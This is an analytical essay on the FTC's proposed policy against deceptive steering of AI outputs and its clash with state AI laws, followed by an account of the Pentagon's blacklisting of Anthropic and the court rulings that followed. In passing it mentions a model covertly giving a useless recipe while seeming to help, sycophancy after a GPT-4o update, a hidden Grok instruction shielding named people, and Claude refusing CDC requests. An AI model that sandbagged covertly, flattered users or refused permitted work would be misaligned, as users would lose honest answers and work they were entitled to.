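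The FTC's own past decisions pose a more serious obstacle. Moriarty recalls a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel. The FTC's staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners rejected this argument because treating pure silence as deception would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". They relied instead on the ban on *unfair* practices, which requires a substantial injury to consumers. The FTC takes no position on unfairness in the new proposal, and ICLE thinks an unfairness claim would probably fail because the supposed injury would be speech itself.

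If the theory is right, it applies to much more than politics. Moriarty points out that users might equally expect a chatbot to recommend products for their benefit and not an advertiser's. The theory could also cover flattery. A person who asks GPT-4o to assess a business plan doesn't expect it to try to please them, yet one update in 2025 had roughly that effect.

How it applies to safety training is less clear. An open refusal to explain how to spread a virus deceives nobody, because the user can see the refusal. A model that gave a deliberately useless recipe while appearing to help would come closer to what the FTC describes. The company could answer that reasonable people expect such recipes to be withheld, but it couldn't be sure the FTC would agree. Arnold & Porter expect the industry to object that terms such as "accuracy" and "best output" are undefined and hard to apply to systems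 that must also be safe and secure.

### Why Colorado's law is said to conflict

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helped make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. The term included disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that applies equally to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage.

The FTC argues that a developer deceives customers who thought they were buying the best available prediction if, fearing liability, it adjusts its model to turn down fewer people from some group and hides the resulting loss of accuracy. In the FTC's view, complying with Colorado's law is no defence. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the agency as saying that a state law requiring such deception "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

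By then Colorado had repealed those rules, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Moriarty explains that the replacement rules use existing civil rights laws as the standard for AI systems. The FTC objects to these rules too, because they might still make a developer liable for discrimination by a customer.

The argument depends on the assumption that reducing disparate impact makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center rejects this in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, citing more than a decade of research. A well-known 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues supports its position. They examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a substitute for how ill they were.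 Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent and made the software better at finding sick people.

But if a lender's model predicts defaults correctly and default rates differ between two groups, forcing equal approval rates will make its decisions less accurate as predictions. A legislature may still decide the trade-off is worthwhile, because the difference in default rates may itself result from past discrimination. The FTC is right that such a trade-off can exist, but it has not shown that Colorado's law would usually produce one or that companies would conceal it.

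Federal law does not automatically override a state law, even one that makes AI less accurate. The FTC Act contains no clause that displaces state AI laws, so any override has to be implied from a conflict between the two. The clearest conflict is when a company can't obey both laws. ICLE gives the example of generic drugs, where federal rules prevented manufacturers from making label changes that state law required. An AI company, by contrast, can obey both Colorado and the FTC. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, it could do so by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of their expectations of accuracy.

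The other kind of conflict arises when a state law is an obstacle to the purposes of a federal one. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that a law like Colorado's presses developers to make adjustments that are difficult to disclose fully. This is the better argument, but a court would want evidence that full disclosure is difficult. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would also be an awkward advocate for it because, according to Moriarty, he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

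The FTC claims only that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, which nobody disputes. A policy statement also can't settle the matter, because it lacks the force of law. The privacy group EPIC argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that the FTC is trying to get around Congress, and that companies that ignore state AI laws are more likely to deceive consumers than companies that obey them. EPIC also fears that the threat of a lawsuit will discourage compliance. Even a weak legal argument could have that effect, because a cautious company may not want to be the one that tests it.

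### "Truthful" until someone alters it

The wording of the December order and of the FTC's title, which describes developers suppressing accuracy and states requiring changes to truthful outputs, implies that a model was accurate and truthful before anyone intervened. This resembles censorship, in which a text is complete until someone crosses out the parts they dislike.

A base model contains no accurate original text for training to censor or distort, because it imitates people's mistakes along with everything else they write. Asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, it may well say yes, because people often do. In 2021 researchers collected 817 such questions in a test called TruthfulQA and found that the larger models of the time generally did worse, apparently because they were better at imitating popular errors. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 did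 only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, but that training on human ratings improved its score considerably. In 2022 the company had found that similar training roughly halved the rate at which GPT-3 invented information, from 41 to 21 per cent, on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text.

In these cases the supposed tampering made the models more truthful. Training can also do the opposite. The same ratings made GPT-4 a poorer judge of its own accuracy, and raters reward flattery. A critic who says that training has distorted a particular model's answers could therefore be right, but would have to show it by comparing those answers with the facts. Comparing them with the base model's answers would not prove distortion, because there is no special reason to think the base model's answers were true.

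Every assistant on the market has also been through this process. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that a company can't produce a usable assistant without it, and that each stage involves someone judging which outputs to prefer. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF overstate the case when they call accuracy an "incoherent" standard for language models. They argue that there is no single correct output, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. But accuracy on factual questions can be measured by asking a chatbot a thousand of them and counting the correct answers, and the FTC's own example is about a factual question. The objection is much stronger for questions without a single correct answer. An account of the American founding may give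 slavery one sentence or five paragraphs without containing a false statement. The developer has to choose some proportion, and there is no neutral one for the FTC to enforce.

The FTC's best reply is that it can drop the picture of an undistorted original model, concede that every model has been steered, and still object to a developer that hides where it is steering. A restaurant that advertises vegetarian soup and uses beef stock deceives its customers, even though no soup existed before the cook made it. The FTC's exemption for hallucinations is consistent with this reply, since a rule about accuracy as such would have covered them.

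This reply supports the theory of deception, at least for a company that has made a definite promise, but it does little for the December order. Identifying a state law that alters "truthful outputs" requires first knowing which outputs were truthful, whereas one can judge a hidden aim without an unaltered model for comparison.

If hidden aims are the problem, disclosure is a sensible remedy, and the dispute is about what companies should disclose. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object to making a company announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, which they compare to forcing someone to profess a belief. They would accept factual disclosures, such as a standard model card or the system prompt, and cite a 2026 study in which 89 per cent of participants favoured some openness about system prompts. A rule on system prompts would address only part of the FTC's concern,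 although the three groups think it would address the core of it. Developers put most of a model's character into its weights, so a company could publish a harmless system prompt for a model that it had trained to be partisan.

### The charge of censorship returns

Some of the sharpest criticism came from organisations that share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agree that Colorado overstepped and want Congress to set national rules. But they distinguish between a government that imposes an ideology on AI systems and a company that chooses one for its own, and say that the FTC has confused the two. To enforce its policy, the FTC would have to compare a company's declared ideology with its model's answers and decide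 whether they matched. They conclude that the policy repeats Colorado's mistake and does what the administration has condemned in Europe as "foreign censorship".

ICLE also favours uniform federal rules. It ends its comments with the Supreme Court's warning against "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", the propaganda department in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Andreessen had already used the novel's Thought Police to attack people who wanted restrictions on AI, so both sides now cite Orwell. ICLE adds that the market already disciplines AI companies, and cites the public criticism that led Google to stop Gemini from generating images of people. This is a good example, but it involves an error that anyone could see. Users would be much slower to notice a chatbot that left out one side of a dispute over tax.

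Two groups of critics compare chatbots with the press. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine an agency that made newspapers either change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer about their ideology. TechFreedom notes that encyclopedias and cable news channels have also promised balance, and that the FTC has not acted against them because nobody can verify such a promise objectively. In 2004, campaigners asked the FTC to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", and the FTC declined.

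Is "censorship" a fair description of the proposal? The FTC would not forbid any opinion, and a company could keep its slant by disclosing it. However, few companies would want to tell customers repeatedly that accuracy comes second. If they changed their models to avoid the notice, a government agency would have influenced what chatbots say about politics, much as the Rhode Island commission's letters influenced booksellers who were free in theory to ignore them.

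The FTC's examples strengthen the suspicion that its policy is politically selective. It warns about "equity" and "historical injustices", both concerns of the left. The hidden instruction in Grok's system prompt that shielded Musk and Trump would have illustrated the FTC's theory better than its hypothetical examples. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The word "censorship" fits a selective policy better than it would fit an even-handed requirement to disclose political instructions.

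### Did the wording matter?

The administration already wanted to stop states from regulating AI before it began to speak of truthful outputs. On 1 July 2025, three weeks before the order on "woke AI", the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill. Executive Order 14365 followed after an attempt to put the moratorium into a defence bill also failed. Moriarty lists among the order's measures a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, a possible federal disclosure standard and a recommendation for legislation. None of these measures depends on the claim that state laws make models produce untruthful outputs.

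Officials had other motives too. Ferguson said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American "global dominance" in AI. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that the FTC also drew on a separate executive order against disparate-impact liability. In August, the FTC followed the proposal with a statement on that subject, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*. Ferguson had earlier dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, arguing that the complaint stretched Section 5 and violated the First Amendment. Moriarty finds that dissent hard to reconcile with the new proposal, but concedes that the complaint isn't public. If the two cases are as similar as they look, the politics of the AI outputs explains Ferguson's different positions better than any general view of the law.

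The wording may still have affected the form of the policy. The FTC can act against deception, but it can't challenge a state law merely because companies find it burdensome. Describing a discrimination law as one that makes models produce falsehoods therefore gives the FTC a reason to be involved, which complaints about a "patchwork" of state rules would not have done. But the lawyers may have chosen Section 5 first and then looked for words to suit it, in which case the phrase "truthful outputs" resulted from the strategy.

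Drafts and internal messages could show which came first. Votes would also be evidence. If senators who rejected the moratorium accepted the same limits on states in a bill to protect truthful AI, and gave protecting truthful AI as their reason, the description probably influenced their votes. Court rulings will eventually provide another test. A judge would have accepted the metaphor if they assumed that an adjusted output must be less truthful instead of asking for measurements from before and after the adjustment.

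Changes by companies would be harder to interpret. If a developer dropped its checks for discrimination, the FTC's language might have persuaded it, or it might just fear a lawsuit. An equally threatening proposal with a neutral title, such as "Disclosure of Objectives in AI Systems", could have had the same effect. Colorado's retreat is also a poor test, because its legislature had already postponed the law in August 2025, more than three months before Trump wrote that the law could force models to produce false results.

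## What part did words play in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic?

On 27 February 2026 President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a contract dispute because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. Trump's order on "woke AI" seven months earlier had instead concerned the answers that models give.

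### From a speech to a blacklist

The fullest account of the events is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which she ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms had always ruled out those two uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the restrictions on those two uses.

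On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Three days later he spoke at the launch site of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. *US Secretary of War Hegseth visits Elon Musk’s SpaceX* quotes his promise that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke" and would have no "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He also confirmed that the Pentagon would adopt Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026).

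Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

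Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump announced his ban at 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, and Hegseth followed with the designation and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal determination is dated 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

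Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she struck down the ban, the order to contractors and the designation under the first law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law. It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. It had apparently not decided by early December, so the second designation still stands.

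### What each side wanted

The government argued that elected authorities and the law should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. A commander also needs to know in advance that the tool will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Still, a general who heard about the question might reasonably have wondered how Anthropic would respond to the next operation.

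Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, it said AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an agency can buy commercial records about people without a warrant, and software could combine them into profiles of millions of people.

The reliability argument would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough, which the Pentagon could test for itself. The argument about gaps in the law is more lasting, but filling those gaps is normally Congress's job. A company that fills one by contract sets a limit on the government that no legislator voted for. However, suppliers may decline to sell for a particular purpose, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

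The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were mainly fighting over who would decide which uses were allowed. "Mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, and under Anthropic's terms the company would have had a say in whether a particular search counted as mass surveillance.

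### How the labels changed the question

| Words | Who used them | What they referred to | Was it about training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological "tuning" | The Pentagon's January strategy | Models made to give slanted answers | Yes |
| "Ideological constraints" | Hegseth, in January | Any limit on lawful military use | Possibly; the phrase covers trained refusals and contract terms |
| "Woke company" | Trump | Anthropic, for insisting on its terms | No |
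| "Veto power" | Hegseth, in February | The two contract terms | No |
| "Guardrails" | Amodei and many journalists | The same two terms | No |
| "Hidden biases or backdoors" | Michael | What Anthropic might put into Claude | Yes, in the case of biases |

Calling Anthropic "woke" turned a question about permitted uses into one about the company's loyalties. A rule against machines that kill on their own has no obvious connection with race or gender, and people can support it for purely military reasons. But someone who accepts that the company is "woke" has no need to hear its reasons. "Veto power" was closer to the facts, since a supplier that must approve exceptions has a sort of veto. But the phrase exaggerated the company's power, because the Pentagon could have carried out the same operation with another company's model.

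Anthropic also chose its words selectively. In an email of 15 January, Amodei said the company's proposals came from understanding how "these particular models behave", which makes the refusal sound like a technical warning. In an essay published the same month, he wrote of "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and the company told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Test results could not settle that moral objection. Hegseth responded to the moral language and largely ignored the technical argument, although he had called the concerns understandable when he met Amodei.

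The limits in dispute were promises by the Pentagon, so Claude's weights would not have changed if Amodei had signed. Lin called them "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had refused to "remove guardrails", which suggests something built into Claude.

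Training did enter the dispute in other ways. The January strategy, as quoted by Defense One (2026), barred models whose ideological "tuning" interfered with "objectively truthful responses". That complaint was about slanted answers, which Anthropic's two terms did not concern. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version and not the one made for government. Safety training had hindered a public body's work, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Months after the designation took effect, the government's lawyers argued in court that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow its own "moral and policy judgments".

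### "Subvert" or "manipulate"

The most important words in court were those in the two statutes. The law before Lin defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The law before the D.C. Circuit uses "any person" instead of "an adversary", and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

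In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admittedly "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Safety training could therefore count as manipulation even if the company meant well. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

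The ordinary meaning of "manipulate" covers nearly everything a developer does to a model, including teaching it to answer politely. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the neighbouring words, such as "sabotage", limited it to deceptive and subversive acts. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is an advocate's overstatement, since the secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But every leading model is trained to refuse some requests, so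 every leading developer could meet the first part of the test on the majority's reading.

The judges also differed over what Anthropic could do to a model already in use. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic showed that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Lin treated that as nearly decisive. Katsas answered that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". The metaphor is apt because an army will want upgrades, but it leaves out the Pentagon's own tests of each new version, which let it reject one that refuses too much. Those tests can miss things. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court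 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" and kept its safeguards. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud service, decide how to train and filter them, and involve staff with security clearances. It said it shared the objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the contract referred to existing law and Pentagon policy on both. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater".

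The two companies had similar stated aims but different contracts. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where they were lawful. OpenAI let the law determine what was forbidden and relied on technical measures for the rest. If OpenAI's model refused a lawful request, the Pentagon could call that a fault and ask OpenAI to fix it, whereas Anthropic would have had the right to object. This difference may well explain why OpenAI's negotiation succeeded and Anthropic's failed.

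It does not explain why the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a potential saboteur. A company that runs a model on its own servers, with its own filters, can interrupt a military operation more easily than one that hands over a finished model and cannot see how the customer uses it. If officials had mainly feared interruption, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them at least as much.

### Contract, speech or politics?

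The disagreement over contract terms is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The disagreement alone less easily explains why Trump banned Anthropic from agencies that had no part in the negotiations, or why Hegseth forbade contractors to deal with the company even on unrelated business.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The company had kept its two restrictions for two years while receiving security clearances and praise, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from a similar timeline, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s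 “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Although Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, it had still won a $200 million contract, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the new term.

The dates can't settle this, because Amodei made his final refusal and his public criticism in the same statement. Both judges therefore looked at Hegseth's post of 27 February, but they read it differently. Lin took the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military to mean public pressure. Katsas discounted phrases such as "virtue-signaling" as rhetoric and stressed the demand for access for every lawful purpose. Lin's reading better explains the memo's complaints about the press, while Katsas's better explains why the Pentagon put up with years of advocacy. The insults probably hurt the government's case in California,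 where Lin used them as evidence of its motive.

Politics may also have played a part. In the leaked memo, Amodei said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. Despite the "woke" label, parts of the administration were still open to working with the company. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. By September the administration was openly divided, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

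The government's written rationale was a four-page memo, and the file before Lin did not show which milder measures officials had considered. We also can't tell from it what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused in private. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't help much, because the two companies differed in their terms, their public tone and their relations with the administration. A more revealing case would be a company on good terms with Trump that publicly insisted on Anthropic's two limits.
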